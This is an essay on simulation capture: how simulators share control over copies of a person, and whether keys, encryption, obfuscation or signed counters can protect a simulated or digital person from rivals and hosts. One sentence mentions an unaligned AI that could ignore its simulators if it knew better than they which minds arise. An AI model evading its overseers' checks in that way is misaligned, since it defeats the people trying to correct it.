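A simulator who wants to influence Alice's choice loses influence if a rival runs many more copies of her. Suppose he runs nine copies of Alice and offers a reward for saving a forest. His control share is 90%, and the real Alice has the other 10%. If Carol then runs 90 more copies and offers the same reward for cutting the forest down, his share drops to 9% and Carol's is 90%, so Alice cuts it down.

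Most simulators probably have mixed aims. Suppose Bob values a state at 100, with 90 coming from the lives of his own copies and 10 from influence over their choices. If he shares control with an equal rival, he keeps 2.5 of the 10, so sole control is worth at most 7.5 more to him, compared with 75 if all 100 came from influence. The commenter was right that only "a certain sort of simulator" would value sole control highly.

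If Bob cares how every copy of Alice fares, he has a different reason to object to Carol. If she mistreats her copies of Alice, he may want to stop her even if she has no effect on what his own Alice chooses. Owning that choice wouldn't satisfy him, because he wants the mistreated copies not to exist.

The simulators who most want influence also face a problem that the comment doesn't address. To influence the real Alice, Bob has to run copies that match her, so the state he cares about also exists in a world he can't reach. Encrypting his computer won't hide that state from Carol, because she can model the real Alice directly. He could fully own an invented state that exists nowhere else, but then his copies would give him no influence over anyone outside his computer.

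Alice and those who control the world where she really lives are therefore best placed to block other simulators. They might do it to stop Bob and Carol from capturing her. This somewhat supports the commenter's suggestion that there is a reason observers live in places that are hard to capture, though the reason would be defence more than ownership.

Most observers may still live outside protected states. If every run counts equally, the fraction of observers in protected states is the fraction of runs that take place there. If one simulator in ten protects everything it runs, the rest protect nothing, and all of them run equally many observers, only 10% of observers are in protected states. Simulators who want happy people, entertainment or predictions have little reason to protect what they run, and they may well run most of the copies.

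## Can a state be kept from being recomputed by other simulators?

Carol lives in a universe that Bob can't reach, and she wants to run the same Alice that he runs. Hiding his files won't stop her, because she never had access to them and works only from what she can deduce about which worlds exist. To be the only one running Alice, Bob needs a state that Carol can't reproduce from that knowledge, either at all or with the computing power she has.

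### What irreducibility prevents

Clément L thought that irreducibility might be a natural obstacle, since it makes simulations poor tools for prediction. Several readers replied that useful simulations seldom have to match a real system exactly. Engineers simulate the turbulent air inside a jet engine even though the small eddies in the simulation never match those in the real engine. They want a design that works whatever the eddies do, so a random sample of possible flows is enough. If a design fails in 1% of runs, 300 simulated runs have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. Another reader pointed out that people also simulate invented situations, such as a sudden pandemic. Such a simulation can run slower than real time because the pandemic hasn't started.

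Clément L answered that a simulation that omits details will drift from the real system because small differences grow. This is true, but it matters only to a simulator who wants the exact future of one particular world.

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that irreducibility makes a process unpredictable only if we demand perfect precision, an unlimited time span, or a single method that covers every case. An irreducible process has no shortcut to its exact result. Counting bacteria that divide in two each generation does have one. Starting from a single bacterium, a program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs over a billion additions to count them after 30 generations, but a program that doubles the total needs only 30 steps. If we accept less precision, an irreducible process can have a shortcut too. The physicists Israeli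 and Goldenfeld took irreducible cellular automata (grids of cells like the Game of Life) and merged neighbouring cells into blocks. Some of the resulting coarser patterns followed simple rules and were easy to predict.

Even if Carol wants an exact copy, irreducibility doesn't stop her, because it only rules out shortcuts. *The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) calls a computation reducible if a machine of the same type can produce the same output in fewer steps, and proves that some physical systems containing a computer are irreducible. If every such system had a shortcut, the computer inside could use it to predict how the system would end up, then produce an output that made it end up differently. The prediction would be wrong, so at least one such system has no shortcut.

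The contradiction arises only because the computer can change the system it predicts. Carol's computer has no effect on Bob's universe, so she can rerun its history as long as she carries out every step. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but it doesn't determine how long each step takes or set a deadline for finishing. Gorard concludes that the idea of a computable universe can't be used to predict the future, only to reproduce what has already happened, which is enough for Carol.

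### How much energy a copy would take

Carol might still lack the resources to run all those steps. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) uses two physical principles to estimate the energy required. The holographic principle sets a limit on the information a region can contain, which grows with the region's surface area. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, which depends on the computer's temperature. Vazza generously assumes that the computer is as cold as empty space.

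| What the simulator runs | Bits to store | Energy needed just to store them |
|---|---|---|
| **The visible universe in full detail** | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | About 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| **The Earth in full detail** | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | Roughly that of a whole star cluster converted into energy |
| **The Earth in as much detail as experiments have probed** | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | The Sun's output over two minutes |

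In the third case, storing the simulation looks feasible, but running it is much harder. The required level of detail is set by very energetic neutrinos, particles that pass through the Earth. To track them, the simulator has to update everything about 10³¹ times per simulated second. The fastest computer that physics seems to allow is a black hole, and it would need at least 1.3 million years to simulate one second. A century would take about 300,000 times the present age of the universe. Vazza adds that quantum computers wouldn't help, because these limits come from physics, not present technology.

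These figures depend heavily on simulating the whole planet in as much detail as the neutrinos require. Bostrom required only enough detail that the people inside wouldn't notice anything wrong. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay accompanying Edge and Brown's (2026) commentary on Vazza's paper, objects that the paper doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Another reply to Vazza, *Astrophysical Constraints … from a Biological Point of View* (2026), proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers need them. A simulator could compute a neutrino's path when a detector was about to record it and leave the Earth's interior almost blank the rest of the time.

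Vazza accepts that some descriptions need far less information. For example, a statistical description of the large-scale pattern of galaxies takes fewer than 10¹⁸ bits. But Vazza doubts that an error-free simulation covering every scale could be much smaller than the estimates. That seems right for an exact copy, but a copy that only has to convince its inhabitants could be much smaller.

Vazza also considers a simulator who can somehow track the neutrinos with longer time steps, each equal to the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory. Each simulated second would then take between 40 seconds and about three hours. That is too slow for forecasting, but a patient rival could simulate a century in roughly 4,000 to a million years. She would still need about as much power as a quasar emits.

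The largest gap in this defence is that Carol's universe may not resemble ours. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with the same laws but different values for six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. Each constant could vary over 40 orders of magnitude. In some of these universes, a simulator could run the third kind of Earth at full speed with the power of one nuclear reactor. Nobody knows whether life could arise there. But Bob wants to keep out rivals in every universe, so he can't assume that they would need as much energy to run a simulation as we would.

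### Making a small state depend on a large world

The comment on sim-blockers suggests deliberately making a small state harder to recompute by having it depend on large-scale phenomena. It doesn't describe a design, but one way to read it is that Bob draws a key from his own world. He might measure the brightness of a million stars so precisely that the last digit of each measurement depends on small movements of gas. He then scrambles the million digits into a single number and uses it to set the details of Alice's town, such as the weather, people's dreams and how coins land.

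Anyone who wants to run exactly this town now needs the key. Bob got it with almost no computation because his universe runs the stars whether or not he looks at them, but Carol has to simulate them to get the key.

The key also prevents her from saving effort with a rough simulation. Without it, she could blur the stars and nobody in the town would notice, but now a single wrong digit would give her an unrelated key. Even if she got each digit right with a probability of 99.999%, she would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of getting all million right. If Bob could make the key depend on every detail of the visible universe, she would have to store about 10⁷³ times as many bits as Vazza's third Earth requires.

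For this to work, the key has to affect something that matters. If it changes only the colour of a pebble that nobody ever sees, Carol can pick any colour and still run the same observers. If it changes the clouds, but Alice would open her letter under any sky, the key still hides the state of the town, but Carol can learn what Alice will do by running any version of it. Bob could hide Alice's policy too by letting the key influence her decisions, but then she would act partly at random, which he may not want.

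### Guessing the key

Suppose the key is k bits long and Carol knows everything about Bob's town except the key. There are then 2^k possible towns, and she has to run all of them to be sure of including Bob's. If k is 20, that is 1,048,576 towns. Each extra bit doubles her work and adds almost none to Bob's. The table shows how long she would need at a billion towns per second.

| Key length | Possible towns | Time to run them all |
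|---|---|---|
| **20 bits** | 1 million | A thousandth of a second |
| **128 bits** | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |
| **256 bits** | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁶⁰ years |

But Carol may not need to run Bob's exact town to influence Alice's choice. Suppose k is 20 and Carol runs 1,000 towns with random keys. The chance that one of them is Bob's is only about 0.1%. Alice, however, sees some weather and cannot tell whether it came from Bob's stars or Carol's dice. If every run counts equally, Carol runs 1,000 of the 1,001 towns Alice could be in. Carol therefore has 99.9% of the control over Alice's choice, although she has almost certainly never run Bob's state.

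The result reverses if Alice knows the right key. When she sees it, she expects only about 0.001 copies of herself on Carol's computers for every one on Bob's, so Bob has 99.9% of the control. The secret therefore protects Bob's influence only if Alice can recognise it and Carol can't work it out. Similarly, the unaligned AI that Soares and Matolcsi argued about could ignore its simulators only if it knew better than they did which minds really arise.

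Bob can't solve this by writing the key into Alice's memory, any more than he could with the random number on her wall. He needs a test that Alice would trust wherever she was. One candidate is a mathematical puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, like the ones Bitcoin miners solve. Alice might accept a key only if a standard scrambling function turns it into a binary number that begins with 80 zeros. Finding such a key takes about 2⁸⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) attempts, but Alice can check it by running the function once.

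A key that passes the test shows Alice that somebody did a great deal of computing, but not that it was Bob. Carol can also solve the puzzle, and can then use her solution in as many towns as she likes. So the test keeps out only simulators who lack the computing power to solve the puzzle.

A test can also help Carol if it lets her check guesses at Bob's own key. This might happen if Bob uses the same key to scramble a message that she can work out. She could then check a million keys in a moment and run only the correct town, instead of running a whole town for each guess. A 20-bit key would be useless against this, so Bob needs a key long enough that searching for it is infeasible even with quick checks.

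### Recomputing the key

If Bob's universe is deterministic, meaning that its laws and starting conditions fix everything that happens, Carol doesn't have to guess the key. She can simulate the stars from the beginning and read it off. If she already knows which universe she wants, a 10,000-bit key is no harder to recompute than a 20-bit one, because the same history fixes every bit.

The stars therefore increase the computation needed to run Alice, but they don't keep her secret. The size of the increase depends on how Carol found her. If Carol would otherwise have run the town alone, she now has to simulate a million stars as well. But if she found the town by running Bob's entire universe, she has already computed the key. The blocker doesn't hinder simulators who work that way, and they are the ones most likely to know that Alice exists.

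The extra computing also matters less to a simulator who wants many copies. Suppose simulating the stars takes a million times as much computing as simulating the town. Running one copy of Alice would take Carol about a million times as much computing as it would without the key. If Carol runs a million copies, she can simulate the stars once and reuse the key, so each copy takes on average only twice as much computing as it would without the key.

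Irreducibility does help Bob, because if the stars had a shortcut, Carol could find the key without simulating their whole history. But Gorard's theorem shows only that some systems have no shortcut, and Bob would have to hope that his stars are among them. His key also depends only on events that could have affected the starlight before it reached him, so Carol can leave the rest of the universe out of her simulation.

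### Keys from quantum measurements

Bob can prevent this kind of recomputation by generating his key randomly. Suppose he sends 20 photons, one after another, at a mirror that reflects half the light and lets the rest through. He writes down a 1 for each photon that passes through and a 0 for each that bounces back. If each photon does only one of these things, and nothing beforehand determines which, Carol would have to guess the key even if she knew the laws and starting conditions of Bob's universe perfectly.

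On the many-worlds reading of quantum physics, every photon does both. Bob's universe splits into 1,048,576 branches, each with a different key and its own Alice, and each with about a millionth of the total weight. If Carol simulates the photons on a quantum computer, her simulation splits in the same way. For every key there is one Alice in Bob's universe and one in Carol's, with equal weights, so Bob and Carol each have half the control, just as they would without a key.

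Carol may not need a quantum computer. She can make 20 quantum measurements of her own and run an ordinary simulation with the resulting key. Since her universe splits too, every possible key turns up in one of its branches, so she covers them all by running one simulation in each branch. But if the key is tied to many other details of Bob's world, she can't generate it separately and may have to simulate the physics that produced it.

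If Carol instead always uses the same key, say 20 zeros, then she is almost certainly running any Alice who sees 20 zeros, and Bob is certainly running any other Alice. But if the Alices don't know which key Carol chose, each should still think there is an even chance that Carol is running her.

These results assume that an observer's measure follows the weight of her branch, and that weights in separate universes are comparable. Rejecting either assumption could change the shares. Still, Bob can't rely on quantum randomness to keep Carol from recomputing the state unless he is confident that each measurement has only one outcome.

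Quantum physics seems to offer Bob another kind of protection in the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The proof is short. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two, such as 0 + 1. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine turns 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two independent copies of 0 + 1 would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1), which is 00 + 01 + 10 + 11. The machine has therefore failed to copy the combination. (The full calculation includes numerical factors that don't affect the argument.)

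The no-cloning theorem would stop a thief who stole Bob's qubits from copying them without knowing how he prepared them. Carol never touches the qubits, but she needs a description of their state, and anyone with a full description can prepare as many copies as they like.

Listing the amplitudes of a general state of 300 qubits takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. But if Bob made the state by following a short procedure, that procedure also fully describes it. If he set each of 20 qubits at random to one of four states, Carol has to choose among 4²⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion. Bob's choices amount to a 40-bit key, and she can guess it, recompute it or reproduce the branching as before.

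### Which protections assume that some problems are hard

A truly random key needs no assumptions about mathematics, provided that Carol can't test her guesses. However clever she is, she can only run more variants. The puzzle, and any key she can test guesses against, depend on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. A one-way function can scramble a key quickly, but recovering the key from the result would take impossibly long.

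If one-way functions exist, P ≠ NP. Roughly, P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. As of December 2026, nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Fortnow believes that they do, but doesn't expect to live to see a proof.

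Even P ≠ NP might not be enough for Bob, because it would mean only that some cases of these problems are hard. He needs a function that is hard to reverse for nearly every key he might draw.

Researchers have also used a stronger assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under ETH, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so a better method could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor.

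ETH is false. In October 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that an AI model had found. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm without human input. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written a simpler, self-contained proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

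2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, which ETH had ruled out, but that fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, a problem with 65,536 variables has an exponent of 65,536, which is no better than trying every possibility. The exponent would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best existing method for solving such problems in practice.

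The refutation doesn't show that one-way functions are impossible. They only have to take more than polynomial time to reverse, and the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

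The refutation rules out one kind of function that Bob might have wanted, one that scrambles a key in a number of steps proportional to the key's length, k, but is exponentially hard to reverse. Finding the key that gives a particular result would be a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables is also proportional to k. However small a positive c is, the new algorithm solves that problem in fewer than 2^(ck) steps for long enough keys.

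The new algorithm doesn't help against more complicated functions. Suppose that scrambling a 128-bit key takes 30,000 steps, which become about 30,000 variables. If the hidden constant is 1, the algorithm needs around 2^30,000 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128, so Carol would do much better to guess the key.

A proof that P = NP could be far more damaging, since a fast enough algorithm would solve Bob's puzzle and reverse any function he chose. But Fortnow points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, likewise warns that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the encryption built on it.

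Bob's more immediate worry is that the function he picks may have a flaw. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found an attack on HAWK-512, a proposed signature scheme designed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that the attack lowers this to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far too many steps to carry out, but a single discovery removed 20 bits of security, as many as Bob's entire key contains. The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but found nothing that threatens the full cipher.

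Later in 2026, another of Anthropic's models found a new way for quantum computers to attack two encryption standards based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Three companion papers support the security of lattice-based systems. The attack is impractical on Earth, but the people Bob wants to keep out may have a larger universe, where it might be feasible.

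### Rivals with more computing power

Cryptographers on Earth choose key lengths so that no attacker here could try every key. Carol may have enough computing power to try them all. If a 128-bit key is barely long enough against the strongest attacker in Bob's universe, and Carol can do 10¹⁰⁰ times as much computing, Bob needs only about 333 extra bits to be equally safe from her, because they multiply the number of keys she must try by about 10¹⁰⁰.

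He has no similar remedy if Carol can recompute the key. To make recomputing it 10¹⁰⁰ times as hard, he would have to draw the key from a process that takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as many steps, and his own universe limits how large a process he can find. So a key from a deterministic world keeps out only rivals who lack the computing power to simulate that world, while a random key can keep the odds of a lucky guess low against any rival whose computing power has a known limit.

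Carol's computers might also be different from ours. Large quantum computers could factor numbers far faster than any known method on ordinary computers, which would break encryption that relies on factoring being hard. Other physical laws might allow machines that solve every problem in NP quickly. Carol could then solve Bob's puzzle with almost no effort, even if P ≠ NP, because that statement is about machines like ours. If she couldn't test her guesses at a random key, she would still have to run every variant. But she could do that too, for a key of any length, if her universe allowed infinitely many steps.

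Bob can't find out which of these universes exist, so even if he chooses a key long enough for the rivals he considers plausible, he can't know that nobody else is running Alice.

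## Can a state be kept from being read or changed by whoever runs it?

Suppose Frank owns the computer that runs Alice's town and rents it to Bob. Frank can inspect its memory, change anything in it and switch it off. Unlike Carol, who has to work out which Alice exists before she can run her, Frank gets Alice directly from Bob. Frank might even be running Bob's whole universe without Bob knowing it.

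A host has five kinds of power over Alice. He can run her or refuse to. He can read her state to find out what she sees and thinks. He can steer her toward a result he wants by changing that state. He can rewind her to an earlier moment and let her continue differently. He can run several copies of her at once. Nothing can make Frank keep running a program he wants to stop, so Bob can only hope to limit the other four powers.

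### Computing on data the host cannot read

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without being able to read it. A toy version works on single bits. Bob picks a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, he adds together a random multiple of 101, a small random even number and the bit. A 1 might become 7 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 712, and a 0 might become 12 × 101 + 6 + 0 = 1,218. To decrypt a number, Bob divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 (here 5) and even for a 0 (here 6).

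Frank receives only 712 and 1,218. If he adds them, he gets 1,930, which leaves a remainder of 11, so Bob reads the answer as 1. If he multiplies them, he gets 867,216, which leaves a remainder of 30, so Bob reads 0. Both answers are right, and Frank has learned none of the bits. Programmers can build any program from these two operations and the constant 1, so in principle Frank could run a whole town this way.

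The remainders grow as the computation goes on. If Frank multiplies 1,930 by itself, Bob should read a 1. But 11 × 11 is 121, which is more than 101, so the remainder is 20 and Bob reads a 0. To prevent such errors, Frank has to regularly refresh the numbers, which is called bootstrapping. Bob gives him an encrypted copy of the secret key, and Frank uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a small remainder.

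Real schemes use far larger numbers. Many rely on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, which is unproven, like the assumption behind Bob's puzzle. If the assumptions hold, the computation reveals nothing to the machine about the inputs, outputs or intermediate values, as Kun (2026) explains in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*. Frank still learns how large the town is and how long it has been running.

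Encryption also changes how a program has to work. *SoK* (Bian et al., 2026), a survey of more than 125 works, describes computing on hidden data as a different kind of computation, because the machine cannot act on what the data contain. Suppose Alice will see a garden if she opens the door and a hallway if she doesn't. Frank's computer can't check which she did, so it has to compute both scenes and combine them with a formula that keeps the right one.

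This removes the main way to make a simulation more efficient. A simulator can normally leave the Earth's interior almost blank until somebody looks at it, but a host who can't tell where Alice is looking can't decide what to leave out. Bob could allow a fixed amount of detail and hide where the program uses it, but the program would then have to use that full amount all the time.

Frank can still change data he can't read. If he adds 1 to 712, he gets 713, which has an even remainder, so he has flipped the bit without knowing what it was. He can also choose the bit's value, because in the toy scheme the plain number 1 is a valid encryption of 1. If he knows which number controls the snow in Alice's town, he can make it snow by replacing that number with 1. He can also add a rule such as "if Alice opens the letter, it snows", which will work even though he will never find out whether it snowed.

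In *Current limitations*, the Belgian start-up Belfort describes a similar weakness in its encrypted language model. The server can't read a prompt, but it could run a different model from the one the user asked for and return a validly encrypted answer. So homomorphic encryption by itself prevents only reading. Frank can also copy the encrypted numbers or restore yesterday's version of them, as he could with any other file.

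### What encryption costs

Even simple functions take 100 to 100,000 times as long under homomorphic encryption, according to *FHECore* (2026), a proposal for faster chips. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), Kanpak and Unat ran GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, under this encryption on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The user sent a single encrypted prompt and stayed offline until the answer was complete. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each token of the answer (a word or part of one) took another 544 seconds, compared with 4,715 seconds without any optimisation. Storing earlier results reduced the number of bootstraps, which refresh encrypted data so that computation can continue, from 11,751 to 1,072 per token.

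Belfort's model, Bel-0, is much faster. It is an encrypted version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 65 times larger than GPT-2 small. De Poorter (2026), Belfort's chief executive, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 produces about two tokens per second on eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Belfort's more precise figure is 1.7, which works out to roughly 4.7 seconds of chip time per token. The prompt and answer together can't exceed 513 tokens, and the server needs about 45 gigabytes of additional keys for every secret key.

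A town full of people would take vastly more computing, but a mature civilisation would probably have enough. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second. It considers a civilisation that can use a billionth of the computing power that physics allows, or about 10⁴¹ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. Even if encryption made everything 100,000 times slower, one kilogram could run 10²⁰ encrypted brains, compared with 10²⁵ unencrypted ones. Bob would therefore give up most of his copies to keep them private.

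### Encrypted universes and encrypted minds

Bob can make it harder for Frank to steer the town by encrypting the program as well as the data, a method Wolpert (2024) explains in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*. The machine runs a universal program, which can carry out any other program it receives as data, and the encrypted data include the town's program. Frank then can't tell which numbers control the snow. He can still damage the town by changing numbers at random, but he can't choose what happens.

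Wolpert considers a whole universe simulated under encryption. If its simulators lost the key, they would need an enormous amount of computing to read the results, even though the simulation was perfectly accurate. Life would seem normal to the people inside, and they could not determine by experiment whether their simulators had used encryption. A civilisation might even simulate itself under encryption, lose the key, and be unable to understand a computation that contained its own members.

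Wolpert adds that the laws of physics in such a universe might be pure noise, which goes too far. The numbers in Frank's memory would look random to him, but a short program would still be producing them by definite rules. Wolpert makes much the same point in a footnote, saying that a sequence can look random to us and still have a short description.

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that an encrypted mind can probably be conscious even when nobody has the key. She assumes that an ordinary computer program can be conscious. Suppose someone runs such a program encrypted and keeps the key beside the computer. They can decrypt the results and get everything the conscious program would have produced, so encryption seems to be just another layer of software. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't remove the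 consciousness, and neither should each further centimetre, even if the key ends up a light year away. Destroying the key at that distance can't immediately affect the computer, because no influence travels faster than light.

Alice, in that situation, knows what she is thinking. But someone who knew the position of every particle in Frank's computer couldn't work out her thoughts in any reasonable time, even with a quantum computer. jessicata sees three ways to make sense of this:

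- Minds contain something that nobody could efficiently work out even from a complete description of reality.
- Whatever underlies our universe can compute more than our physics allows, and so can work out Alice's thoughts efficiently.
- Reality contains information that physics leaves out, such as facts about large-scale patterns.

jessicata favours the second or third option, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

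The main reply is that a fact can be hard to work out from physics without being anything beyond physics. The commenter J Bostock finds the first option the most intuitive and sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to work out its contents efficiently. Another commenter points out that the state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks to an observer, and that nobody concludes rainbows go beyond physics, even though it might be impractical to calculate their appearance from the individual particles. jessicata answers that it isn't clear the rainbow is hard to calculate in the same sense, since nothing has been encrypted, and that if a difficult computation produces our experiences, it ought to take place somewhere.

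The reply seems right about what physics determines. The numbers in Frank's computer and the rules it follows fix Alice's thoughts whether or not anybody can decrypt them. jessicata's argument does support a more modest claim that matters to Bob. A complete record of the computer's present state needn't reveal what Alice thinks, though a complete record of the past might, because it would include Bob making the key.

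One commenter suggests that an observer could get around the encryption by encrypting a copy of itself under the same key and having that copy examine Alice's mind. If Frank did this, his copy would know what Alice was thinking, but he couldn't read the copy either. If he knew enough about the program to connect the copy to Alice, it could still reward or punish her inside the town, and he could influence her choices without learning what they were.

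### A home that travels with the person

Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, worries that someone could obtain a digital person's code and run many copies in horrible conditions. As a defence, he proposes changing the code before anyone else gets it. The person first receives a simple virtual "home" and controls everything in it. They decide what to see and hear of any outside message, can retreat from any outside world they visit, and can pause themselves for as long as they like. A program obfuscator then scrambles the person and the home together.

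Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. Christiano uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Homomorphic encryption gives answers that only the holder of the key can read, whereas an obfuscated program can contain a key, decrypt its own data and give Frank unencrypted answers.

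It isn't necessary to obfuscate the person's entire life as one long computation. A small obfuscated program, the controller, can advance it one step at a time:

1. Frank gives the controller the person's current state, in encrypted form, and a new input, such as a message.
2. The controller checks that the state carries a valid signature made with its own hidden key. If not, it stops.
3. It decrypts the state and computes the person's next state and reply.
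4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then gives it to Frank along with the reply.

If Frank changes even one bit of the stored state, the signature no longer matches and the controller stops. He can't make it snow unless the home allows it. He can only choose which inputs to send, and the person decides what to do with them.

The main obstacle is the slowdown from obfuscation, which Christiano puts at a factor of something like ten billion. To reduce it, the controller could leave most of the work to homomorphic encryption and only check and decrypt the results. Christiano guessed that the slowdown from homomorphic encryption would eventually settle at 100 to 1,000 times, which is towards the lower end of the range in *FHECore*. With further shortcuts that exploit how brain simulations work, the whole scheme might make a person run only half as fast, or it might still slow them down by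 a factor of 10,000. Christiano expects it to remain too expensive for most digital people.

It could also fail if somebody breaks the cryptography, or if the home's software contains a mistake, which a host can try trillions of inputs to find. Someone might also persuade the person to reveal their own code. One commenter points out that a host could train an AI model on everything the person says and use it to predict them. A host who only wants to know whether Alice would keep a bargain may therefore not need to read her mind.

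### Limiting rewinding and copying

The home doesn't stop Frank from saving a snapshot and trying again. Suppose each wording of a harmful request has a one in a million chance of getting Alice to agree. If Frank restores the same snapshot three million times and changes the wording each time, he has a 95% chance of getting at least one yes. Alice remembers none of the earlier attempts. Christiano argues that ordinary computers alone can't prevent this, because every attempt is a valid way for her life to continue.

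Christiano's simplest solution uses a small piece of hardware that Frank can't open or alter. It contains a secret key and a counter. Each time Frank wants to send Alice an input, the device signs it together with the counter's current number, then raises the counter by one. Alice's controller accepts only an input with a valid signature and the number it expects next. If Frank restores a snapshot that is waiting for input 500, the device will no longer sign anything new with that number.

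However, Frank can feed the snapshot the inputs that the device has already signed, and Alice will then live through the same events again. A commenter noticed this while considering backups. If Frank loses the current version of Alice, he can recover her from an old backup only if he has kept every signed input since it was made.

The counter therefore limits how many different lives Alice can have after Bob installs it. Frank can still run the same life as often as he likes, which increases her measure if every run counts toward it.

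| Protection | Reading | Steering | Rewinding | Duplicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Homomorphic encryption** | Prevented without the key | Possible if the host knows what the numbers control | Possible | Possible |
| **Obfuscated home** | Prevented, except for what the person reveals | Only through inputs | Possible | Possible |
| **Home with a signed counter** | Prevented, except for what the person reveals | Only through inputs | Only to repeat the same events | Only copies with the same history |

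Someone who couldn't build such a device might be able to build a simpler one that reveals either of its two secrets, but never both. In Christiano's second scheme, Frank supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the next step. The controller scrambles all this into a string of 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret Frank must reveal from one of the current devices, and Alice doesn't continue until he has revealed all 100 secrets. If he later tries a different input at the same step, the string will almost certainly be different, so he would need the other secret from at least one device, which he can no longer obtain.

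A third scheme replaces the trusted hardware with a small quantum computer, relying on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The quantum computer holds a secret that the controller knows, and before each step it has to change the secret irreversibly and prove that it did. Christiano gives this idea at least an 85% chance of working, although experts would have to fill in some of the steps. The scheme fails if Frank has a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home, since he could then undo everything. It also can't protect Alice from someone who has a copy of her from before she set up the secret, because that person can set up a new secret for every copy.

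A commenter suggests using a public blockchain, a shared record that people extend by doing a lot of computing. Alice would post her name and a scrambled summary of her state, then wait for others to add many blocks before continuing. If she saw too many posts from other versions of herself, she would refuse to continue.

The commenter admits that a malicious host could show Alice an old version of the blockchain, cut off before those posts, and add blocks of his own. The defence is that convincing blocks take a lot of computing to make. Even then, the defence limits only the number of different versions of Alice, since exact copies would all make the same post. It is reasonable against a host with no more computing power than the people who maintain the blockchain, but a host who runs their entire world could produce as many blocks as he needed.

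### A host who runs the whole world

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard examine the case where the host runs everything, including any equipment people use to protect themselves. Brassard co-invented quantum cryptography, which uses quantum effects to reveal eavesdroppers.

If the host uses an ordinary computer and the simulation has no errors, the people inside have no defence. Any quantum effects they see are ordinary calculations, so the host can copy every number without disturbing anything. Distance doesn't protect them either, since places far apart in the simulation may be next to each other in the computer's memory, and the host can pause everything while he looks. Errors might show people that their world is artificial. For example, radiation might flip bits in the computer's memory, and some of those flips might disrupt the simulated physics. But knowing they had a host wouldn't help them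 keep him out.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think that a simulation of a world like ours would probably run on a quantum computer, because quantum physics seems to take far too long to simulate on an ordinary one. This limits what the host can read. Precisely measuring the position of every electron in a table would give the electrons enough momentum to destroy the table. The host could instead measure a small random sample of the quantum information, but that would also leave traces.

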